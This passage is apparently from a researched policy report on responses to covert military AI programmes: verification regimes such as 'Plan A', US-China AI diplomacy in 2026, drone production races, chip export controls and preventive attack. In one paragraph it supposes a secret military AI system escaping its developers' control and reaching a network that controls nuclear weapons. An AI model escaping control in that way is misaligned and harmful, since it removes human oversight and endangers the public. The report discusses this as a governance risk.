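Lamberth and Scharre think a total ban on military AI is unworkable but that states could prohibit particular uses. They suggest intrusive inspections, as well as restrictions on computing hardware or on features that outsiders can observe, such as a drone's size, weight and payload. None of these measures would reveal a small research programme, though limits on size and payload could make its results less useful.

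### The regime in *Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A* contains the most detailed recent design for an agreement, in which the United States and China slow AI development together. Scott Alexander calls the agreement "trustless" in *Introducing Plan A*, meaning it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can.

Under the agreement, both governments first tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to the other's factories. They then trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres called whitesites. Auditors from the other country check the monitoring equipment there, which Alexander says would take a year or two to get ready. Existing companies continue to train and sell models, but only in whitesites and below a shared limit on capability. The two governments raise the limit together until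 the mid-2030s, when they pause at systems about as able as the best human experts.

The plan thus covers all AI chips, whatever their purpose, so no one has to distinguish civilian computing from military. Taken literally, it would also require an army to train its own models in a building that a rival's auditors could enter. The equipment is supposed to show what kind of work the chips are doing without revealing its content. If it failed to protect military secrets, the plan would face the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

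In its plan, the AI Futures Project assumes that American leaders are unusually wise but tries to portray China realistically. Its forecasters think China would agree because it shares many American fears about AI and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Friedman considers this too simple. He writes that China's leaders also regard technological independence as essential to the regime's security and to military modernisation, and that official policy combines support for AI safety with a strong commitment to sovereignty. He thinks the plan simplifies American politics just as much.

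One reason Plan A doesn't simply halt AI is that the agreement could collapse. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The plan therefore aims for the world to get what it needs from the agreement within a decade or two.

Other readers objected that tracking every AI chip would create a "global panopticon". Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, where he recalls a Washington insider's complaint that people in Silicon Valley treat ordinary regulation as if only a world dictatorship could enforce it. The objection is much stronger for small amounts of compute than for data centres that cost billions, because an agreement that had to track every cluster of eight chips would cover universities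 and small companies.

A stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would halt work towards superintelligence until it could continue safely. It concedes that this would give up America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. It argues that a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous still, but a government that doubts this would see mostly the drawbacks.

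### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control entirely in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that China wants arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat.

They expect cheating to favour China because American courts enforce treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its members ignored the rules. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War and to the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. Because China trails in advanced models and chips, an agreement that slowed both countries would hurt the United States more.

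Dodge and Hochberg also argue that AI is the wrong kind of thing to limit. Arms control counts weapons and caps their number. But one AI model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a fraudulent email at noon and help to design a protein in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They think that computing time, trained models and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped, and that verification against a hostile government is almost impossible. (This part of the article was largely written by the AI model Claude, as they disclose, and they then edited it.)

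Dodge and Hochberg also worry about agreements that share technology in return for restraint. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 offered countries civilian nuclear technology, and some of the equipment and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. They fear that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, would have the same effect. They would rather the United States and its allies denied China the chips, tools and expertise it needs, without asking for its consent.

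Supporters of agreements can answer some of these objections. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that China is behind and would cheat if it could. But the plan relies on inspectors in Chinese data centres, not on Chinese courts, and it treats China's weaker position as a reason to expect that Beijing would sign. Whether the United States should offer an enforced tie depends on what American leaders expect from the race. Dodge and Hochberg's objection has merit if those leaders expect to keep their lead and use it safely, but the lead is worth less if they expect the race to produce systems that nobody can control.

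In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to check some kinds of agreement on AI, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. The report, published a year before Dodge and Hochberg's article, suggests that they are largely right about drone software but too pessimistic about large data centres. Inspectors can count chips and measure power to work out the maximum computing time available, even if they cannot tell from this what the chips are doing.

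Dodge and Hochberg's remedy, like an arms control agreement, depends on knowing where the chips are. They cite smuggling through Singapore and Chinese access to rented chips as proof that nobody could enforce an agreement, then call for strict controls on these same channels. Denying China the machines to make chips requires no Chinese cooperation, but tracing chips already sold would be at least as hard without inspectors as with them.

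Dodge and Hochberg's historical cases give their view mixed support. Other countries detected Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty but did nothing about them. The Soviet biological weapons programme is better evidence, because it broke a treaty that had no inspections. But the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles that the INF Treaty banned while American inspectors watched. Dodge and Hochberg say that treaties also kept the United States from learning about the weapons they limited. However, New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, which provided information that satellites could not.

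### Where diplomacy stands at the end of 2026

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, amid the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Its expiry left the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, without a binding limit on their long-range nuclear forces. It also removed the best working example of the kind of inspection that an AI agreement would need.

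The United States and China have never had a bilateral arms control treaty. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement set up no inspections, but neither government had to give up much to make it, since neither had an obvious wish to let a machine make that decision.

Presidents Trump and Xi went a little further at the White House in September 2026. According to the American account that Lonergan quotes, they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the vaguer Chinese account, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and AI must remain under human control. Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures because they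 restrain neither country and include no verification or enforcement.

The United States and China have not yet publicly agreed on what counts as an incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested several possibilities. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, proposed reporting any case in which an AI agent breaks into computers in either country, but said both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report such cases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished deliberate attacks from accidents during AI research.

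The channel would come closest to covert programmes when used to report research accidents, but it would also be least reliable for them. A state whose secret military system escaped its control could report the accident only by admitting that the system existed. It might do so if the danger were great enough, for instance if the system had reached a network that controls nuclear weapons. It would have good reason to stay silent about less dangerous accidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries would allow.

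The White House had said that the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that a summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance it. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but press accounts of the summit describe no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unconfirmed whether the exchange took place.

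The main result on AI was an understanding about military decisions, and nearly everything publicly known about it comes from Bessent. On 20 November he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement as covering only a "major military operation". Ships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and these might break a rule about any military decision but not one about major operations.

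China's version was less specific. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as saying the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The quotation doesn't mention military decisions. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

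Even if both sides meant the same thing, the understanding covers only how they use AI, not what they develop. A state could keep to it while secretly designing missiles or training a targeting model, as long as a person approved each major attack. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a commander had weighed a decision or just followed the software's recommendation.

The United States and China are still competing. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The Pentagon had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, less than a week after Xi's visit to the White House. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

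More than a hundred countries have been discussing autonomous weapons for over ten years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, its members gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

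Most governments wanted more, and in October 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, but they could not make these three join. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also not cover the other uses of AI in secret research. For example, a missile that AI designed but a soldier launched would not be an autonomous weapon.

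## Matching a rival's production

A state that suspects a rival of covert research but cannot get it to accept limits can still respond by building weapons. It can do this without inspectors or anyone's consent, and can start while diplomats are still arguing about what the rival has done. Success depends mainly on how late the state starts, how fast it can expand its factories and how the rival interprets the build-up.

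Matching production means building enough forces to cancel a rival's advantage, usually with the same kind of weapon. For example, a state that discovers 10,000 hidden drones builds 10,000 of its own. Offsetting means cancelling the advantage with a different weapon, such as cheap interceptors that shoot drones down. Hedging means preparing before any discovery by keeping spare factories, parts and trained workers so that production can start quickly. Allison and Herzog use "hedging" to describe a state that keeps open the option of building a bomb, but here it describes the state that is worried about a rival.

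*Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) calls forces "similar" when a state matches its rival's weapons and "complementary" when it offsets them. Two fleets of battleships are similar, while bombers and the fighters that intercept them are complementary. Most arms races have involved similar forces, perhaps because generals and politicians can compare them by counting. To compare complementary forces, a state has to judge how well one weapon works against another, and it can be badly wrong without finding out until a war starts.

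Offsetting a rival's advantage makes more sense than copying it when copying would not remove the danger. A navy whose submarines have become easier to find needs quieter submarines, because learning to find the rival's would not hide its own. Offsetting can also be cheaper than matching. Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, rejected trying to match the Soviets "tank for tank, ship for ship or aircraft for aircraft", and hoped that stealth aircraft would force them to replace their air defences at enormous cost.

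Armies are now offsetting drones in this way. By November 2026 the Pentagon had sent its forces in the Middle East more than 24,000 counter-drone systems that year but only about 1,300 one-way attack drones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. But offsetting still needs factories. The United States has lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate cited in Defense Daily's *Pentagon Plans $450 Million Buy For Drone Dominance’s ‘More Complex’ Phase 3*.

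### Races in quantity and races in quality

Huntington also distinguishes races in quantity, in which states build more of the weapons they already have, from races in quality, in which they replace them with better ones. He compares a race in quantity to a marathon, which the state with more resources and determination tends to win. A race in quality is more like a series of sprints, each from a new starting line, because a new weapon reduces the value of the old stock, and the state with the most old weapons loses the most.

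Britain faced this problem in 1904, when Admiral John Fisher proposed a battleship armed entirely with big guns. HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made every earlier battleship much less valuable. In 1908 Britain had 63 older battleships to Germany's 26 (2.4 to 1), but its lead in authorised dreadnoughts was only 12 to 9 (1.3 to 1). Many Germans welcomed the new design because it gave them a chance to catch up.

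Huntington thinks Fisher was right anyway. Several navies had been considering such a ship since 1903, and the United States authorised two similar ones in March 1905. If Britain had waited, another country would have started the new race first. Britain had more shipyards and kept its lead. German strength in dreadnoughts and the related battlecruisers peaked at 64% of Britain's in 1911.

An earlier race shows the risk of waiting, even for the stronger navy. In 1858 France began building ironclads, wooden warships protected by iron armour, while the British Admiralty went on buying timber. In the autumn of 1860 France started ten more. The British learned of these the following February and ordered nine in response. By May 1861 France had 15 ironclads built or under construction to Britain's seven, and it kept parity or better until 1865. In 1866 Britain led by 19 to 13. Britain had discovered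 the second French programme within months, and matching it worked, but for about five years France could have fought with an equal or stronger ironclad fleet.

These cases support Huntington's view that a lead in quality rarely lasts. He argues that scientists in different countries who work on the same problem tend to find the same answer at about the same time, and that a new weapon takes so many years to reach mass production that rivals learn of it and start their own. AI could weaken both reasons. A state with much more compute might find answers that its rivals would not reach for years, and software takes almost no time to mass-produce. Stealth also fits his view poorly, since foreign stealth fighters entered service more than 30 years after the American one.

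Huntington considers races in quantity more likely to end in war, because they take a growing share of a country's money and manpower, and governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice. He also claims that war becomes less likely as a race goes on. The editors who reprinted his essay in 1987 calculated that the arms races on his list that ended in war had lasted about five years on average, and those that petered out about 20. These averages support his claim less than they seem to, because a war cuts a race short, so races that end in war will usually be shorter whatever caused the fighting.

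### Catching up from a late start

Suppose a state discovers that its rival has 10,000 drones and is adding 1,000 a month. The state needs six months to make a decision and prepare a factory. It then starts at 500 drones a month and steadily raises its output, by 250 a month each month. If *t* is the number of months since it started, the two stocks are

rival's drones = 16,000 + 1,000 × *t*

responder's drones = 500 × *t* + 125 × *t*²

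The rival starts at 16,000 drones because it kept building during the six months. The last term is the extra output from the growing factory. The two stocks are equal when *t* is about 13.5, at roughly 29,500 drones each.

The responder therefore draws level 19.5 months after the discovery. Its shortfall peaks at 16,500 drones two months after it starts, when its monthly output reaches the rival's. By the time the stocks are equal, the responder is making nearly 3,900 drones a month, almost four times as many as its rival. Unless it slows down, its lead will soon be large enough to worry the rival.

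The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Months from discovery until the responder draws level |
| --- | --- |
| The example above | 19.5 |
| The responder starts immediately | 11.2 |
| The responder's output cannot exceed 2,000 a month | 26.5 |
| Better software makes each of the rival's drones worth two | 29.1 |
| The responder's output cannot exceed 1,000 a month | Never |
| The rival also raises its output by 250 a month, from the month the responder starts | Never |

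Spare capacity could allow a state to start production immediately. A state that starts six months sooner reaches parity more than eight months sooner, because the rival has less time to add to its stock. This hedge is therefore most valuable to a state that expects to discover a rival's program late.

The case where the rival has better software is the most relevant to covert AI research. A responder that counted drones would stop at 29,500 and think it had caught up, although its force was only half as effective as its rival's. To match the rival, it would have to improve its own software or find out how good the rival's was, which is much harder than counting aircraft.

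### When both sides keep doubling

The rival in this example builds at a constant rate, so a responder that keeps expanding eventually catches up. A late start does more lasting damage if both sides' output grows exponentially. Suppose two states follow the same path of growth, but one starts later. Once both are well under way, the ratio between their stocks settles at

ratio = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

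The doubling time is how long output takes to double.

| Doubling time | Ratio after a 6-month delay | Ratio after a 12-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 1.2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 12 months | 1.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 6 months | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 months | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

If drone output doubles every year, a rival with a six-month head start has 1.4 times as many drones as the responder, and better tactics might make up for the difference. If output doubles every three months, the rival has four times as many. The ratio stays the same as both sides grow, but the absolute gap widens. If the rival has 40,000 drones and the responder has 10,000, three months later they have 80,000 and 20,000. To catch up, the responder has to increase output faster than the rival. Even if the responder's output doubled every two months and the rival's every three, catching up would take a year.

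The delay in this formula includes both the time the programme was hidden and the time the responder spent preparing. If industry grew this fast, warning would therefore have to come much earlier to be in time.

Whether AI could greatly speed up industrial growth is in dispute. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI and robots could make industry grow far faster than it ever has. At first, AI would tell human workers how to produce more. Later, robots would replace the workers and build factories that made more robots. They estimate that such a system could double itself about once a year even with today's physical technology, and faster with better technology. The world economy, by comparison, takes more than 20 years to double. They reason that replacing human labour would remove the main limit on growth, because factories can make more machines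 but not more people.

Sceptics expect other constraints to slow production instead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new inventions change an economy only as fast as organisations can adapt to them, which usually takes decades. A robot factory would also need ore, electricity, land and spare parts, and the slowest of these to obtain would limit its output even if the robots worked through the night.

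For drones, it may not matter much who is right about the economy as a whole, because one small industry can grow fast much more easily than a whole economy and could be enough to upset a military balance. Ukraine's defence ministry says drone deliveries have risen to almost 3.7 times their level of a year before, which implies a doubling time of about six months with mostly human labour. That pace depended on foreign money, imported parts and a much lower starting level.

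### How many drones states are making

The war between Ukraine and Russia is the best current test of how fast states can build weapons, because each is mass-producing drones to use against the other. Most of these are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a nearby target using video from an onboard camera. Long-range attack drones are much bigger, and states make far fewer of them.

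President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones of all kinds a year and planned to double this with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave an unofficial figure of 8–9 million FPV drones for 2026 (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). Ukraine also makes about 300 long-range drones a day and aims for 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

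Some reports exaggerate the growth. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports a 370% rise, but the ministry's figure was 3.7 times the earlier level, which is a 270% rise. That figure also counts the drones the ministry received rather than all drones produced, so some of the increase may be drones that would previously have gone to other buyers.

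Nearly all the figures for Russia come from Ukrainian officials, mainly the military intelligence agency, HUR. Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to a report to Ukraine's commander-in-chief described in Censor.NET's *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*. Its main long-range attack drone is the Geran, which it developed from Iran's Shahed. HUR estimated that Russia was making about 3,000 jet-powered and 2,800 propeller-driven Gerans a month in August, according to UNN's *Production of jet-powered "Shaheds" in Russia has exceeded the output of conventional* (2026). In October, NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026) reported an estimate of 10,000 drones a month. That estimate probably includes decoys, as does HUR's total of about 100,000 for the year in RMF24's *Rosjanie będą mieli czym strzelać.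 Nowe doniesienia o pokaźnych zapasach* (2026).

Katola (2026) reports in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* that HUR sees the year's order as an attempt to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. But El Español's *Rusia fabrica 3.000 drones Geran-4 y Geran-5 al mes* (2026) points out that nobody has independently verified HUR's figure for jet-powered drones. HUR knows more about Russian factories than almost anyone else outside Russia, but it may have a reason to overstate their output, because Ukraine needs its allies to take the threat seriously.

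The United States makes far fewer. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Ukraine makes that many in about a week, by Zelensky's figure. The Pentagon ordered roughly 30,000 after its first competition among manufacturers and planned to buy about 60,000 after the second. Defense Daily reports that the next phase should add another 60,000 for at least $450 million, or about $7,500 each, with an option for 40,000 more. The Pentagon has also bought 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company.

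China does not publish its military drone output, so any total would be a guess. Its companies dominate the world market for small civilian drones and make many of the motors, batteries and other parts that both Ukraine and Russia use. China could therefore probably expand production faster than any of the others. Since so much of this capacity is civilian, rivals could watch it grow for years without learning whether China meant to use it for war.

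### What limits a surge

Russia's Geran output shows how hard it can be to expand production of a more complicated drone. It rose only 5%, from about 5,500 a month in March to 5,800 in August. Russia was switching to faster jet-powered models, and HUR's deputy head said that Russia cut total output in July while it retooled its factories, according to LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* reports that Russia took about two and a half years to go from experimental jet drones to making 3,000 a month. A responder that had to develop a comparable drone from scratch might therefore wait much longer than the six months in the catch-up example.

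The engines are a bottleneck. Russia still depends on Chinese jet engines that cost $35,000–40,000 each, according to 24 Канал's *У ГУР відповіли, скільки дронів-камікадзе "Герань" змогла накопичити Росія* (2026). If it imported one for every jet drone, it would spend $105–120 million a month on engines. Export controls can exploit this kind of dependence to limit a rival's output.

Materials and buildings also take time. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year, raising output by 78% by 2029. That percentage implies that Russia now makes about 36,000 a year, which is roughly its output of jet drones. Measured against all Gerans, the increase would be about 40%. Satellite images show construction on about 340 hectares at Alabuga, where Russia makes the drones, but El Español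 reports that the purpose of the new buildings is unknown. An open-source analyst told LB.ua that Russia was unlikely to make more than 200 attack drones a day by the end of 2026, though it might once the new workshops opened.

A state at war also uses up the weapons it is trying to stockpile, while a rival building in secret during peacetime would lose hardly any. According to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's HUR reveals size of Russia's Geran attack drone stockpile* (2026), Russia had about 6,200 Gerans in August. It had launched a record 8,150 long-range drones in May. At that rate, its stock would have lasted little more than three weeks if every drone launched had been a Geran.

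A lack of money can hold back production even when factories are ready. Ukraine's defence minister says in UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) that predictable contracts allow companies to plan production and order components in advance. A state that wanted to hedge could pay companies in peacetime to keep slow-to-deliver parts in stock and production lines ready.

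Keeping a production line ready may also be wiser than stockpiling drones, because drones go out of date quickly. In the Pentagon's first competition of 2026, only 24% of the drones flew 10 kilometres. In the second, some months later, all 11 models that tried the long-distance test flew 15 kilometres. A state that had bought its whole stock after the first competition would have had much worse drones. But a production line is useless if the war ends before it starts delivering, so a hedging state still needs enough finished weapons to survive the first months.

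### Arming against a threat that may not exist

Building weapons for defence can make a state less safe, because its rival cannot be sure what the weapons are for and arms too, leaving both poorer and more afraid. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis, who did much to develop the idea in the 1970s, argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Outsiders would struggle to tell what long-range attack drones are for, because a state could also use drones built for deterrence to start an attack. Interceptors are less threatening, which is another reason to prefer offsetting, although a state that can stop its rival's drones may feel freer to use its own.

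Covert research makes the dilemma worse because the responding state may misjudge what it is trying to match. In 1914 the German general staff believed that France had 121,000 more soldiers than Germany, while the French believed that Germany had 134,000 more than France. If each had tried to make up the difference, at least one would have expanded its army to close a gap that did not exist. Huntington also describes a British scare in 1909, when the government ordered four extra dreadnoughts because it wrongly suspected that Germany was building ships beyond its announced programme.

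The best-known false alarm is the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was already ahead, but Kennedy's government kept building, and the country eventually fielded 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had more than 1,500 intercontinental missiles. It might have built many of these regardless, but the American build-up gave it a strong reason to do so.

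The agencies had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make, but Soviet leaders chose to make far fewer. Analysts could repeat this mistake with a country with a large civilian AI or robot industry, because its potential military output would be enormous whatever its intentions. Satellite images eventually corrected the missile estimate, but they could not reveal a similar mistake about software.

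Doing nothing has also been disastrous. Huntington writes that Stanley Baldwin's government was reluctant to believe reports of German air rearmament in the 1930s, which seriously delayed Britain's own. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* contrasts this failure with British foreign secretary Edward Grey's claim that the arms race before 1914 had made war "inevitable". The two cases suggest opposite lessons, and a government that suspects a covert programme will not know which lesson applies.

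Huntington thinks the danger is greatest at the start of an arms race and again if the challenged state responds late. By then the rival has an advantage and may go to war before losing it. In the catch-up example, the rival's lead is largest eight months after discovery, and the rival can see that the lead will be gone within a year. A responder might reduce this danger by first offsetting the most threatening part of the rival's force.

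In a mathematical model by the political scientist James Fearon, matching a rival's production can bring stability. Two similar states may keep arming until neither could gain enough from a sudden burst of production to make an attack worthwhile. They may instead fight at the outset because reaching that level would cost too much. Peace is more likely if technology favours defence and neither state greatly values conquest, but the results are less predictable if one state can build faster than the other. If AI made a sudden burst larger, states would presumably need more weapons to feel safe and be more tempted to fight early.

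Hedging, or preparing to build weapons without yet building them, is the least risky response to weak evidence. If analysts think there is a 45% chance that a hidden programme exists, the government can order engines and prepare a factory. This costs much less than building 30,000 drones, and the government can stop if the suspicion proves false. The preparations may still alarm the rival, but they pose less of an immediate threat than finished drones would.

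### Building while offering to talk

NATO's response to a new Soviet missile is the main historical example supporting the argument that a build-up can lead to disarmament. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe, starting in 1983, while offering to negotiate limits. Talks began in 1981, but the Soviet delegation walked out when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983. Negotiations resumed in 1985, and in 1987 the two sides signed the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

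Supporters of the decision argue that the deployment made the treaty possible. The Soviet Union had little reason to give up the SS-20 while NATO had nothing similar to give up in return. The American Pershing II also frightened Soviet leaders, who believed it could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. On this view, a state should first match its rival's weapons and then offer to give up its own in exchange for the rival's.

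Critics give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons and doubted that nuclear weapons made his country safer. His predecessors had faced the same NATO plan and refused to give way, but in February 1987 Gorbachev removed a major obstacle by dropping his demand that any agreement on these missiles also restrict American missile defences. Critics also point out that the deployment at first ended the talks and made 1983 one of the most dangerous years of the Cold War.

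Both explanations may be partly right. Gorbachev could hardly have traded away Soviet missiles for American ones that did not exist, but the American missiles alone had not persuaded the Soviet leaders before him. With only one case, historians cannot tell what he would have done without the deployment.

NATO also had advantages that a state facing covert AI research would lack. It could see the SS-20s from satellites, so both sides knew what they were negotiating about, and its four-year timetable left time for talks before its own missiles arrived. A state that offered to give up its new drones if a rival ended a covert AI programme would first have to get the rival to admit that the programme existed.

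## Denial, sabotage and preventive attack

A state that cannot reach an agreement with its rival or catch up by building its own systems can try to take away the rival's advantage. Espionage does this by copying the rival's work. Denial keeps chips or other inputs from the rival. Sabotage damages the programme, usually in secret, while an attack destroys it openly by force. Governments tolerate spies and export controls far more readily than bombs, so a state with weak evidence has good reason to try espionage and export controls first.

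### Copying the work

A trained AI model is a set of files, so a spy who copies them gets the results of the training without paying for it. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. It might then stay competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind.

A state that stole a rival's AI model would still need chips to run it. With a tenth as many chips as the rival, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. The stolen model would also go out of date unless the state could steal the next one or learn how the rival had made it.

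A stolen model can be useful even to a state that never runs it. The Walker spy ring helped the Soviet navy mainly by revealing how noisy Soviet submarines were, and a stolen targeting model could show an army how to hide from it. Copying a laboratory's files would also probably reveal what the laboratory was doing, which a state that bombed it might never learn. However, the spies have to find the laboratory first, and a covert military programme is likely to guard its files better than a company does.

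*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the lack of a clear American strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI as a significant gap. It recommends a detailed, mostly classified plan for officials and a short, less specific public warning. The threatened responses would include economic sanctions.

### Keeping chips from a rival

American controls on AI chips are the largest current attempt at denial, but they changed so often in 2026 that their effect is hard to measure. In January the US Commerce Department began to review sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included a 25% tariff, independent testing, checks on buyers, and a cap on exports at half the quantity shipped to American customers.

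By 11 May the department had approved the transfer of 879,868 chips to companies with links to China, according to a congressional report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so the approved chips would equal nearly 900,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of only about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025.

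Most of these chips seem not to have arrived, because for much of 2026 the Chinese government kept them out so that its companies would buy Chinese ones. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, as saying that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, and gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

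Chinese companies can also use chips abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign computing could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. A rule issued on 16 November is meant to close this gap. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give Chinese companies access to the computing power of more than about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to five countries where the risk of diversion is high, including Singapore and Malaysia.

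The evidence on whether the controls work is mixed. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If so, the controls have not kept the best chips away from Chinese companies, though the patterns don't show how many chips the companies used or how they got them. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in getting the rule changed, but he would have less reason to complain if Tencent could easily get chips elsewhere.

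The controls help a suspecting state mainly against large programmes. The November threshold is more than 90 times the size of the eight-chip clusters that were enough for about half the innovations in Barnett's study. A government can also give its army priority for the country's chips, so a shortage would probably hurt civilian companies before it hurt a secret laboratory. Denial cannot stop the research, but it can limit how many models such a laboratory runs and how many designs it tests.

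### Why hidden programmes can cause war

A preventive attack is one a state makes because it expects its rival to become more dangerous later. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains why such attacks happen and why they sometimes hit states that have no programme.

In their argument, a rival can invest in a weapon that takes time to develop, so the suspecting state has a chance to attack before the weapon is ready. If the suspecting state can see the investment perfectly, there is no war. The rival does not invest in a weapon dangerous enough to justify a war, because it knows it would be attacked, and the suspecting state lets it build anything less dangerous.

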